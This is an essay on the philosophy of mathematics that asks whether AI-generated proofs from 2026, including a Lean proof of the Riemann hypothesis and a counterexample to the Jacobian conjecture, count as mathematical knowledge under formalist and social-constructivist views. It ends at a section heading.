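# What mathematics is, and whether machine-made proofs count as mathematical knowledge

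## What a proof is, and four machine-made results to judge

The philosophy of mathematics studies what mathematical statements are about and how people come to know them. Nearly everyone agrees that 7 is prime and that no future discovery will change this, but philosophers disagree about why. Formalists hold that mathematics is the manipulation of symbols by fixed rules, and social constructivists hold that it depends on human practice and agreement. Platonists think it describes abstract objects, such as numbers and sets, that would exist even if nobody had thought of them. Intuitionists think it consists of constructions that people carry out in their minds.

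For a long time mathematicians could leave this dispute to philosophers, since they proved theorems and read one another's proofs whichever side was right. It began to matter in practice in 2026, when AI systems settled several famous open problems, some with proofs that no person had read. Whether such a proof gives anyone mathematical knowledge depends in part on what a proof is.

### Informal and formal proofs

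A proof is an argument that derives a mathematical statement from others. These derivations start from axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, as in journals and textbooks. For example, here is an informal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. The reader has to fill in that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b), and that a + b is whole if a and b are. Research papers leave out much larger steps, on the assumption that a specialist can fill them in.

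A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a symbolic language, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a stated rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits this definition to the German mathematician David Hilbert, who gave it about a hundred years ago. Hilbert's version, as Nesterov gives it, has a single rule, which allows one to write down B after A and "A implies B".

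A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 is short enough to give in full, with slightly more generous rules than Hilbert's. The language has the symbols 0, S, + and =, with brackets. S(x) is the number after x, so that 1 is an abbreviation for S(0) and 2 for S(S(0)). Two axioms govern addition:

- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

One rule allows any expression to replace a letter in an axiom, provided it replaces that letter everywhere. Another allows either of two expressions to replace the other if an earlier line equates them. The proof then has three lines.

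1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0). This is the second axiom, with S(0) for x and 0 for y.
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0). This is the first axiom, with S(0) for x.
3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)). This is line 1 after S(0) has taken the place of S(0) + 0, as line 2 permits.

Line 3 is 1 + 1 = 2 with the abbreviations written out. To check line 2, a program substitutes S(0) for x in the first axiom and compares the result with the line, symbol by symbol. If the line were S(0) + 0 = 0, no substitution would produce it and the program would reject it. The check doesn't use the connection between S and counting, or even the idea of a number, so passing it doesn't show whether these two axioms correctly describe the numbers people count with. Making every step explicit also lengthens a proof. With Hilbert's one rule and the usual textbook axioms for logic and equality, the same three lines grow to about a dozen.

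Long proofs are tedious to write that way by hand. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and a computer checks them. Mathematicians mostly use one called Lean; Isabelle is an older alternative. The user writes compressed code, and the software expands it into elementary steps. (In Lean, the proof above shrinks to one short command to compute both sides and compare them.) The kernel, a small part of the program, then accepts or rejects each step. As long as the kernel works properly, no invalid step gets through, even if the rest of the software is full of bugs or the code comes from a careless student or a language model. Lean's users also share Mathlib, a library of human-reviewed definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on. Turning an informal statement or proof into a formal one is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI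 does it.

### The usual account of how they are related

Mathematicians hardly ever publish formal proofs. Nesterov, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, knows of no one who has tried to submit an article written strictly to Hilbert's standard, and calls the boast that this standard makes mathematical proof absolute "a convenient lie". If so, we still need to explain why the informal proofs in journals are any good.

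On the usual view, an informal proof is good because someone could turn it into a formal one. The philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson survey defenders of this "Standard View", which they themselves reject (Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*). The defenders differ over how close the two kinds of proof have to be. On Yacin Hamami's strict version, a proof is rigorous if and only if a routine procedure would translate it into a formal proof. On Jeremy Avigad's looser account, an informal statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal proof, and a correct informal proof can be turned into one "with enough work", which may include filling gaps and even correcting errors. On Jody Azzouni's account, which is looser still, a published proof serves to convince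 other mathematicians that a formal proof exists, and need not contain the instructions for building it.

One attraction of Azzouni's version is that it would explain why mathematicians usually agree about which proofs are correct, even when they have never met and disagree about other things. On his account, each of them is in effect judging whether a formal proof exists, and that question has a definite answer.

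Against this view, Michael Detlefsen observed that mathematicians do not commonly formalize their proofs, before or after publication, or write them in a way that would make formalization routine. This is a stronger objection to Hamami than to Avigad, who says only that a reader's judgement that a proof is correct *amounts* to a judgement that a formal proof exists, whatever goes on in the reader's head. Fenner Tanswell pointed out that one informal proof can usually be formalized in many ways, and in different systems, so it is hard to say *which* formal proof it is supposed to indicate. A defender can reply that any of them will do, but then the informal proof no longer looks like an abbreviation of a particular formal one, which was much of the view's appeal.

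Weatherall and Wolfson think the explanation has the order backwards. Logicians designed formal systems to capture the arguments that mathematicians already accepted. The fact that good informal proofs can be formalized is therefore a sign that the logicians did their job well, not an explanation of what made the proofs good. There is some historical support for their view, since Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes convinced readers for some two thousand years before anyone had a formal system to put it in. But their objection concerns only the order of explanation, and they grant that correct informal proofs can generally be formalized. Someone who wants to know whether a machine's argument holds up can rely on that match between correctness and formalizability without deciding which explains the other.

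### Four results from 2026

**The Jacobian counterexample.** A polynomial map takes in several numbers and returns equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches or squeezes space around each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then a second polynomial map undoes the first. Several mathematicians, some of them eminent, announced proofs, and according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, every one contained a subtle error. On 19 July 2026, during the football World Cup final, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It was 216 characters long, by the count in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.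 If u stands for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one point back to three places. Confirming the three values takes only school algebra, and confirming the determinant takes a page of calculus. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the counterexample in Isabelle, in an entry dated 20 July titled *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

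Finding the map was harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why it looks like a miracle. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions and is still open in two.

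**The unit distance disproof.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. Some whole numbers are sums of two squares in more than one way (65 is 1 + 64 and also 16 + 49), so a grid contains many pairs of points at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all those distances 1. With better choices than 65, the number of pairs reaches n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. This grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

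On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had found arrangements, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model kept the idea of the grid but replaced the number system behind it with an infinite sequence of richer ones from algebraic number theory. Its proof was informal. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to improve the exposition. Nine outside mathematicians verified a shorter version of the proof and published it, with comments from each of them, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

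Formal versions followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which presents an AI system for autoformalization, gives one in 14,831 lines of Lean that assumes two older published theorems. Another system, Aleph Prover, assumed the same two theorems and needed roughly 33,000 lines. The two versions illustrate Tanswell's point that one informal proof has many formal counterparts.

**The Riemann proof.** The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which extends the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to nearly all complex numbers s. The function is zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other places, and the hypothesis is that these other zeros all have real part ½. Their location determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and the hypothesis implies that the primes are spread as evenly as one could hope. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof,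 made with Claude, of the hypothesis and a generalized form of it. The proof consisted entirely of Lean code, with 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

There was no readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose to publish only the code (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). The next day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it, the software's maintainers certified the proof as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the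 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody has read all 17 million lines, though others have since produced much shorter versions.

**The unread manuscripts.** On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on several hundred problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, Retraction Watch, October 2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs that OpenAI supplied and ran them through a checker, without understanding any of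 them, as McBurnett admits.

That leaves roughly 400 papers with no formal proof. Some of these may have had a reader willing to vouch for them. The rest, the unread manuscripts, had neither a formal proof nor such a reader. They look like ordinary mathematics, and many may well be correct. But an informal proof with a plus where there should be a minus also looks ordinary, and only a careful reader will catch the error.

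### Truth, knowledge and worth

People who disagree about results like these often conflate what makes a theorem true, what it takes for someone to know it, and what makes it worth having.

The question of what makes a theorem true would arise even if there were no computers. Perhaps 1 + 1 = 2 is true because the three lines above derive it from the axioms, or because of how people count, or because of facts about the numbers 1 and 2 that hold regardless of either. A Platonist will say that the Riemann hypothesis was already true when Riemann conjectured it in 1859, and before there were any people. For an intuitionist, a statement is true only when someone has a construction that proves it, so nobody was entitled to call the hypothesis true until a proof existed, and an intuitionist may have doubts about this proof.

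If one of the unread manuscripts contains a faultless proof, the theorem is true, but nobody knows it until somebody checks the proof. In the other cases, people have different kinds of grounds for belief. Readers can check the Jacobian counterexample by doing the arithmetic themselves. For the unit distance disproof, nearly everyone relies on a few specialists. Even some of the nine people who signed the companion paper do, including Gowers, who wrote there that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail. For the Riemann proof, even the specialists rely on software. Philosophers disagree about whether relying on software can give mathematical knowledge or only very good evidence.

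Mathematicians can know that a result is true and still be disappointed by it. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is about as certain as anything in mathematics, but Akhil Mathew, the mathematician whose question prompted the search for it, complained that although one can check it, "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University put the complaint more sharply in an interview quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, saying that if Moses had come down from the mountain with a tablet saying that cancer can be cured, people would want to learn something from the answer as well as have it. Tao's post, two days after the announcement, tried to supply some of the missing explanation by rebuilding the map in a way that relies on fewer unexplained coincidences. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, asked whether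 the unit distance disproof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and settled on "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than anyone had suspected, but it brought no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Buzzard said of the Riemann proof, a few days after its certification, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

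Remarks like these are about the worth of the results, not their correctness. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics, and that some attempted proofs that turned out to be wrong were exceptionally valuable to it.

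## Formalism: mathematics as rule-governed symbols

A proof assistant's kernel checks the three-line proof that 1 + 1 = 2 by comparing strings of symbols with rules. Formalists think mathematicians do much the same thing. On their view, someone who proves a theorem has reached a string of symbols by permitted steps, and nobody has to suppose that numbers or infinite sets exist for the string to describe. The view is attractive because symbols and rules are familiar, whereas it is hard to say what a number is or how anyone could find out about one. Formalists disagree, though, about whether theorems are true and how much of mathematics they can treat this way.

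### From signs to formal systems

Philosophers usually trace formalism to two German mathematicians, Eduard Heine and Johannes Thomae. They associate Heine with term formalism, the view that mathematical expressions refer to signs, so that "7" stands for the sign 7 itself. They associate Thomae with game formalism, the view that the signs stand for nothing. Thomae compared arithmetic with chess. A bishop has no meaning beyond the rules for moving it, and in calculation a numeral has no content beyond the rules for using it.

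Most later readers met these ideas through a hostile critic, the logician Gottlob Frege, who attacked them in 1903. The philosopher Alan Weir, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2011), now thinks Frege was attacking a straw man, and admits to having repeated Frege's account in earlier versions. Frege took Thomae's signs to be marks of chalk or ink, and joked that an infinite series would need an infinitely long blackboard. But Thomae often used "sign" to mean a representation, and said only that signs have no other content *within the calculating game*, so they could still refer to things outside it. It is therefore doubtful that Thomae was a game formalist, though philosophers have continued to discuss the position.

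Term formalists can't identify the number 7 with a particular mark on paper, because there would then be millions of different 7s, and burning a book could destroy some of them. They have to identify it with the *type* of mark that all these copies share. But types of mark are as abstract as numbers, and there are infinitely many of them, so term formalism doesn't help someone who wants to avoid abstract objects.

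In a 1951 book, the American logician Haskell Curry defined mathematics as the study of formal systems and held that a statement in such a system is true if it is provable there. On this view, it doesn't matter what the symbols are made of. Máté (2025), in *Formalism, Hilbert's program*, quotes Curry's later remark that mathematics "is characterized more by its method than by its subject matter". One objection is that this misdescribes what mathematicians are trying to do. A topologist wants to prove things about spaces, and is interested in strings of symbols only when they help with that.

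*Is mathematics like a game?* (Landsman and Singh, 2023) defends a newer version of formalism by comparing mathematics to chess. A chess position is neither true nor false, but the claim that it is *legal* is one or the other. A position is legal if some correctly played game leads to it, and one can prove that it is legal by playing such a game. In this comparison, axioms correspond to the starting position, rules of deduction to the permitted moves, and proofs to games. A theorem corresponds to a legal position that some game has reached.

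So 7 + 5 = 12 is neither true nor false, but it is true that 7 + 5 = 12 follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic (Peano arithmetic). Curry would have called the theorem itself true. Landsman and Singh instead call only the claim that it is a theorem true. One benefit is that people who work with different axioms no longer contradict one another. An intuitionist who rejects some of the usual rules can still agree about what follows from them.

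### Frege's objections

Frege thought that arithmetic consists of truths about abstract objects, and that a mere game could not express any thought. A formalist can reply that symbols can get their meaning from the rules that govern them. Hilbert wrote to Frege in 1900 that axioms define the concepts in them by fixing how those concepts are related to one another. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein later made the same point about chess, saying that a pawn is the sum of the rules for moving it. As Landsman and Singh point out, Frege had already considered this possibility and complained that the rules of chess do not give a piece content in the way that the name "Sirius" designates a star. So the disagreement is about whether a meaningful word has to designate something, which many meaningful words, such as "if", don't seem to do.

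Frege also objected that inference leads from truths to other truths, so without truth there would be no reasoning, only moves. Landsman and Singh can answer that there are still truths about which moves are correct. But they then have to deny that 7 + 5 = 12 is true, although most people find its truth more obvious than anything about Peano's axioms. They agree that seven apples and five apples make twelve apples, but they take that to be a fact about apples, and the theorem to be a yardstick that people hold against the apples. They accept that 7 + 5 = 10 might be a theorem of some "crazy theory", and that it would then be true that it is a theorem there. The theory's only fault would be that it is useless for counting.

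This relies heavily on usefulness, the subject of another of Frege's objections. Nobody uses the rules of chess to design bridges, and Frege thought that only its applications raise arithmetic from a game to a science. Formalists reply that people did not choose the rules of arithmetic at random. They counted sheep and measured fields long before anyone wrote down axioms, and Hilbert regarded geometry as a natural science that became mathematics when people axiomatized it. Rules drawn from experience can be expected to fit it. This is a good answer for counting and elementary geometry, but less so for imaginary numbers, which algebraists introduced in the sixteenth century to solve equations and physicists now use to describe atoms. Hilbert resorted to a "pre-established harmony" between mathematics and nature, and Landsman and Singh leave the details of their own account to later papers.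 I doubt that any formalist has fully answered Frege's objection.

Frege's remaining objection concerns the theory of the game. A bishop can never reach a square of the other colour. This is a theorem *about* chess, not a rule or a move. Similarly, the claim that a formal system is consistent (that no derivation in it ends in a contradiction) is about the system. It looks like meaningful mathematics, and it concerns infinitely many possible derivations. So at least some mathematics seems to be about something.

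Curry could agree, since for Curry all mathematics is about formal systems. Game formalists would find it harder to agree. In 1947 the philosophers Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine tried to account for mathematics using only physical inscriptions. A tower of six 2s, each the exponent of the one below, plus 1 is a number that fits on one line, but a proof that it is prime, or that it isn't, might need more ink than there is matter to make it from. Goodman and Quine would seem forced to say that the question of whether it is prime has no answer. Weir, who is a formalist, thinks this would badly damage mathematics, and argues that anyone entitled to say "there are infinitely many primes" without believing in abstract objects is equally entitled to say "there are infinitely many proofs".

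Landsman and Singh treat the theory of the game as another game with its own rules. But they also hold that whether a statement has a proof is "a matter of fact, whether or not it is known". That seems to me to concede a good deal. Suppose it is a fact that no derivation in Peano arithmetic ends in 0 = 1, however long anyone searches. Then if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, why isn't that equally a fact? Both claims are that an endless search would find no counterexample. Landsman and Singh mention that one could instead count a claim of provability as true only once somebody knows a proof. That would be consistent, but it would bring them close to intuitionism.

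### Hilbert's programme

In the early 1920s some mathematicians, led by the intuitionist L. E. J. Brouwer, argued that the usual reasoning about infinite sets had no justification. Hilbert developed his version of formalism to keep that reasoning without having to claim that infinite sets exist.

The plan relied on dividing statements into two kinds. "Real" statements concern finite things that one can check directly. If numbers are rows of strokes, then 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that 11 followed by 111 gives the same row as 111 followed by 11. "Ideal" statements are about infinite sets and the like, and Hilbert was content to treat them as a tool for deriving real ones. The first step was to write all of mathematics as a formal system, and the second was to prove, using only finite reasoning about strings of symbols, that the system is consistent. Hilbert called the result a "formula game" but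 did not think its rules were arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he meant them to record how mathematicians actually think.

Consistency alone does not seem to be a reason to believe a mathematical theory, just as nobody believes a novel because its plot is consistent. The mathematician Hermann Weyl raised this worry at the time, asking what Hilbert's formulas were worth if they had no meaning. Hilbert had a good answer for one important class of statements, of the form "every whole number passes this test", where a finite calculation settles whether any given number passes.

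Suppose that a formal system can reproduce every such calculation and also has axioms about infinite sets. Using those axioms, somebody derives the statement that every number passes the test. If the statement is false, then some number k fails, and a finite calculation shows that it fails. The system can reproduce that calculation, so "k fails" is a theorem. But "k passes" is also a theorem, because it follows from the general statement, so the system is inconsistent. Therefore, if the system is consistent, every number passes the test.

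This argument doesn't require infinite sets to exist. Someone who thinks they are fictions can still use axioms about them to reach conclusions about whole numbers, and can rely on those conclusions as long as the axioms don't lead to a contradiction.

### The Riemann hypothesis in whole numbers

The Riemann hypothesis doesn't look like a statement of this kind, since it concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers. But Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, building on work by Guy Robin, proved that it is equivalent to the following claim about every whole number n from 1 upwards:

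σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of all the numbers that divide n, including 1 and n. Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The expression exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes exp. For n = 12 the calculation is short:

- The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, so σ(12) = 28.
- H₁₂ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, which is about 3.1032.
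- exp(3.1032) is about 22.269, and ln(3.1032) is about 1.1324.
- The right-hand side is therefore about 3.103 + 22.269 × 1.1324, or 28.32.

So 12 only just satisfies the inequality. The prime number 11 satisfies it easily, with 12 on the left and about 25.7 on the right. Only numbers with unusually large divisor sums come close to failing. MacArevey (2026) proved in *On the Lagarias Inequality and Superabundant Numbers* that the smallest failure, if there were one, would have to be "superabundant", meaning that σ(n)/n is larger for it than for any smaller number. The number 12 is superabundant. Lagarias's proof includes a computer check of every n up to 5,040, and Lagarias notes that any failure would have to be very large.

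A finite calculation could confirm any counterexample n, however large. One would add up the divisors of n, then compute the right-hand side of the inequality to enough decimal places to show that the sum exceeds it. A formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can reproduce this calculation, so Hilbert's argument applies. If such a system is consistent and proves the inequality for every n, then no number violates it.

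Alpöge's Lean proof is of the Riemann hypothesis itself, so deriving Lagarias's inequality from it in Lean also requires Robin's and Lagarias's arguments in Lean. Morrison's *Lagarias criterion is equivalent to RH* set the equivalence as a challenge for Lean users, and the challenge was still open in May 2026, though mathematicians have had the argument on paper since 2001. Given that argument, someone who regards complex numbers and the zeta function as useful fictions can still learn from Alpöge's proof that, if Lean's axioms are consistent, nobody will ever find a whole number whose divisors add up to more than Lagarias's bound.

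### Gödel's theorems

Hilbert hoped to remove the "if". In September 1930 the logician Kurt Gödel announced a result that soon made this look impossible.

Gödel gave every formula and every derivation a code number, so that statements about derivations became statements about numbers. For any consistent formal system S that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognize, he showed how to construct a sentence G in the language of S that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, the derivation would be a finite object, and S could confirm by calculation that it is a derivation of G. S would then also prove "S proves G", which contradicts G. Since S is consistent, it does not prove G. G is therefore true, so S could refute it only by proving a falsehood about numbers. Every such system leaves some statements of arithmetic undecided, a result known as the first incompleteness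 theorem. Adding G as a new axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has an undecided sentence of its own.

The second theorem builds on that argument, which showed that *if S is consistent, then S does not prove G*. S is strong enough to prove this conditional itself. If S could also prove its own consistency, it could derive G. But S can't derive G if it is consistent, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

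Hilbert had wanted to prove the consistency of a system for all of mathematics by elementary, finite reasoning. That reasoning is itself a small part of mathematics, so the system ought to be able to reproduce it, and would then prove its own consistency. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, saw the consequence almost at once and wrote to Gödel, who had already found it. Gödel at first left open that some finite methods might lie outside the system. According to the encyclopedia entry on Hilbert, almost everyone since about 1934 has accepted that the methods Hilbert's school had been using do not lie outside it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but only by using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot justify.

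A few philosophers still defend the programme. Michael Detlefsen has argued that Gödel's formula is only one way to express consistency, and that a system can prove some of the others, though these rely on unusual notions of provability that Hilbert would probably not have accepted. Detlefsen also thinks that Hilbert needed less than people suppose. According to *Hilbert's formalism* (Detlefsen 1998), ideal reasoning must only never prove anything that contradicts what real methods can establish. This answers the objection, based on Gödel's first theorem, that ideal mathematics proves some real statements that real mathematics cannot, but it does not provide the missing consistency proof.

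We can still conclude that if the axioms are consistent, there is no counterexample. The main reason to think they are consistent is that mathematicians have used such axioms heavily for a long time without meeting a contradiction. This is good evidence, but not the certainty Hilbert wanted.

Gödel's second theorem also shows why Hilbert's argument doesn't extend to every kind of statement. Take a consistent system S and add the axiom "S is inconsistent". The new system is still consistent, because S couldn't refute that axiom without proving its own consistency. Yet the new system proves that 0 = 1 can be derived in S, which is false. No calculation will ever expose the error, because however many derivations we check, there are always more left to check. So consistency ensures that a system never proves a false statement that every number passes a test, but it doesn't prevent the system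 from proving a false statement that some number does.

Gödel's theorems are less of a problem for formalists who never promised a consistency proof. A game formalist can accept that neither G nor its negation is a reachable position. Curry's equation of truth with provability becomes awkward, since "G or not G" is provable, and so true, although neither half is. Landsman and Singh avoid this by refusing to call any of these three statements true. They even think Gödel's theorems support their view. Platonists often say that G is true but unprovable, and conclude that truth goes beyond proof. Landsman and Singh reply that one can prove G in set theory, a different system, and that calling G true in a more absolute sense already assumes that numbers exist independently of any axioms. I think they are right that Gödel's theorems don't establish Platonism, but the earlier difficulty remains,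 because they themselves treat the consistency of a system as a matter of fact.

### If mathematics is a game, will AI win it?

The comparison with games has lately found a new use. In June 2026 a number theorist writing in Boston Review set out an argument that had been circulating among mathematicians:

1. People said that AI could never solve Go.
2. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, solved Go.
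3. Go is a game.
4. Mathematics is also a game.
5. Therefore AI will solve mathematics.

The essay uses a formalist's method to show that the argument is invalid as it stands. It replaces "Go" with G, "mathematics" with M and "games" with Γ. The premises are then that some AI solves G, that G belongs to Γ and that M belongs to Γ. There is no premise that what is true of one member of Γ is true of the others. By the same reasoning, if a six-year-old can master noughts and crosses, a six-year-old can master chess.

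A defender could add the missing premise, that AI can master any game with fixed rules and a way to tell good play from bad. Raginsky, in *Games Without Frontiers*, accepts something like this and thinks AI will eventually solve any such problem. Mathematics as formalists describe it has fixed rules, which a kernel enforces, but no obvious way to win. Landsman and Singh admit in a footnote that nothing in mathematics corresponds to checkmate, because every legal position counts as a theorem. Somebody has to supply a goal, such as "prove this or refute it". The kernel can then check whether a program has achieved it.

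The repaired argument has done well with goals supplied in this way. The *Boston Review* essay reports that many mathematicians imagined a million-line AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a nightmare. Five months later there was one of 17 million lines. Still, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem means that neither people nor machines can "solve mathematics" by settling every question from a fixed set of axioms. Go is different because it has only finitely many positions.

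A more serious problem is that "mathematics" changes its meaning between lines 4 and 5. The rules allow a program to derive 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 2 = 3, and so on forever, and each result is as much a theorem as any other. Nothing in the rules makes the Riemann hypothesis more worth proving than a long sum. *Is mathematics a game?*, by Landsman and Singh, quotes Hardy, who thought that chess problems are genuine mathematics but "trivial" because they are unimportant. In three of the four cases from 2026, the goal came from a person (Riemann, Keller or Erdős). If a formalist replies that importance is a matter of taste and not part of mathematics proper, then line 4 and the conclusion are true only of mathematics in that narrow sense.

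Mathematicians also have to choose the rules. Hilbert wanted axioms that were simple and fruitful and that matched what mathematicians already did, and Weyl added that they should be useful in physics. These are reasons for playing one game rather than another, so they can't be moves within the game. Raginsky thinks it premature to predict that AI will take over questioning rules and inventing new ones, and expects people and AI systems to do it together. This doesn't rule out AI systems learning to judge which theorems and axioms matter, but their success at proving theorems they are given is not, by itself, evidence that they can.

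### What formalists should make of the four results

Landsman and Singh finished the current version of their paper in June 2025, before any of the four results, so their view of these results can only be inferred, but they have written about computer proofs in general. In the earlier version, they hold that a proof gives certainty only if it is surveyable, which usually means that a competent person can go through the whole proof and check it. They propose redefining surveyability in terms of computer verification. In the current version, they suggest that computer-verified proofs form a "language game" of their own, and describe informal proofs as easier to understand but not rigorous.

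The Jacobian counterexample should satisfy every kind of formalist. The algebra that confirms it is literally symbol manipulation. Hilbert would consider it a "real" result that doesn't rely on infinite sets, and so doesn't depend on the consistency of any strong axioms.

The unit distance disproof began as an informal proof, which a strict formalist would have regarded as a promising sketch, however many experts approved of it. The Lean versions come closer to satisfying a formalist, but they assume two older theorems. On Landsman and Singh's view, they establish that the result follows from Lean's axioms together with those two theorems. To remove this condition, someone would have to formalize the older proofs as well. Hilbert's guarantee is also weaker here than for Lagarias's inequality, because no single calculation could refute the claim that good arrangements exist for infinitely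 many n.

Formalists have the least reason to be troubled by the Riemann proof. To them, a game of 17 million moves is as legal as a game of three if every move is correct, whether or not anybody understood it. Their remaining doubts would be about the software that checked the proof and the consistency of Lean's axioms. Buzzard complains that nobody knows why the theorem is true. Landsman and Singh would presumably reply that the theorem itself isn't true, only the statement that it follows from the axioms. On their view, the derivation is the reason that statement is true. In the simplest form of Weir's formalism, a sentence is true when a concrete derivation of it exists, so the Riemann hypothesis seems to have become true in 2026. Weir goes on to allow idealized proofs that nobody has written down, which makes this strange consequence easier to avoid.

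Formalists would be strict about the unread manuscripts. A manuscript in ordinary prose is not a record of a game. At best it gives some reason to think that a game could be played, and that reason is weak if nobody has checked the manuscript. Landsman and Singh could say that each claimed theorem already either follows from the axioms or doesn't. But a misplaced sign is an illegal move, and nobody yet knows which manuscripts contain one.

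## Social constructivism: mathematics as agreement among people

Social constructivists think that mathematics depends on human activity. Formalists hold that rules settle whether a step in a proof is correct, but people chose those rules and usually judge whether a proof obeys them. Some social constructivists think that only the acceptance of proofs depends on this activity, while others include mathematical knowledge or even the existence of numbers. Both supporters and critics often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

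### Acceptance, knowledge and existence

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to accept proofs through a social process. Somebody with a new proof explains it to a colleague, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. If the theorem is interesting, other people teach it, shorten the proof and use the result in their own work, and this is likely to expose any serious error. The three were arguing against the plan to prove computer programs correct by formal methods. They thought such proofs would be too long and tedious for anyone to want to discuss, so they would never earn the trust that theorems earn.

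In *Accepted proofs*, the number theorist Granville (2023) calls a proof a "social compact" between its author and its readers. Granville describes how Peter Scholze asked users of Lean to check a difficult argument of his own. Scholze said that a bare verdict of "correct" would have made him extremely suspicious, because he was sure he had made some slips. He was convinced because the people checking the argument kept running into the awkward details he had expected them to find.

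Few people dispute that mathematicians generally accept a proof only after others have checked it. Platonists can agree with this and still hold that mathematical objects exist independently of people. Astronomers also accept a new planet only after others have checked the discovery, but their agreement doesn't create the planet.

Paul Ernest, a philosopher of mathematics education, makes the stronger claim that a private conviction becomes mathematical knowledge when its author publishes it and it survives other people's criticism. He takes "objective" to mean accepted by the community, with no further standard to meet. The sociologist David Bloor reached a similar position from the principle that true and false beliefs should be explained by the same kinds of causes. On this principle, historians who explain a mistaken theorem by its author's training and institutions shouldn't explain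 a correct one by saying that it was true.

In its strongest form, social constructivism claims that people created numbers. The mathematician Reuben Hersh compared numbers to money and laws, which are neither physical things nor ideas in one person's head. A banknote is worth ten pounds only because people treat it that way, but nobody can make it worth twenty by wishing. Things can therefore depend on people in general without depending on any particular person, and Hersh thought mathematics was objective only in this sense. The philosopher Julian Cole has since developed the comparison using John Searle's theory of institutions, on which a community can create a company or a border by collectively recognizing it.

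### Euler's formula and its exceptions

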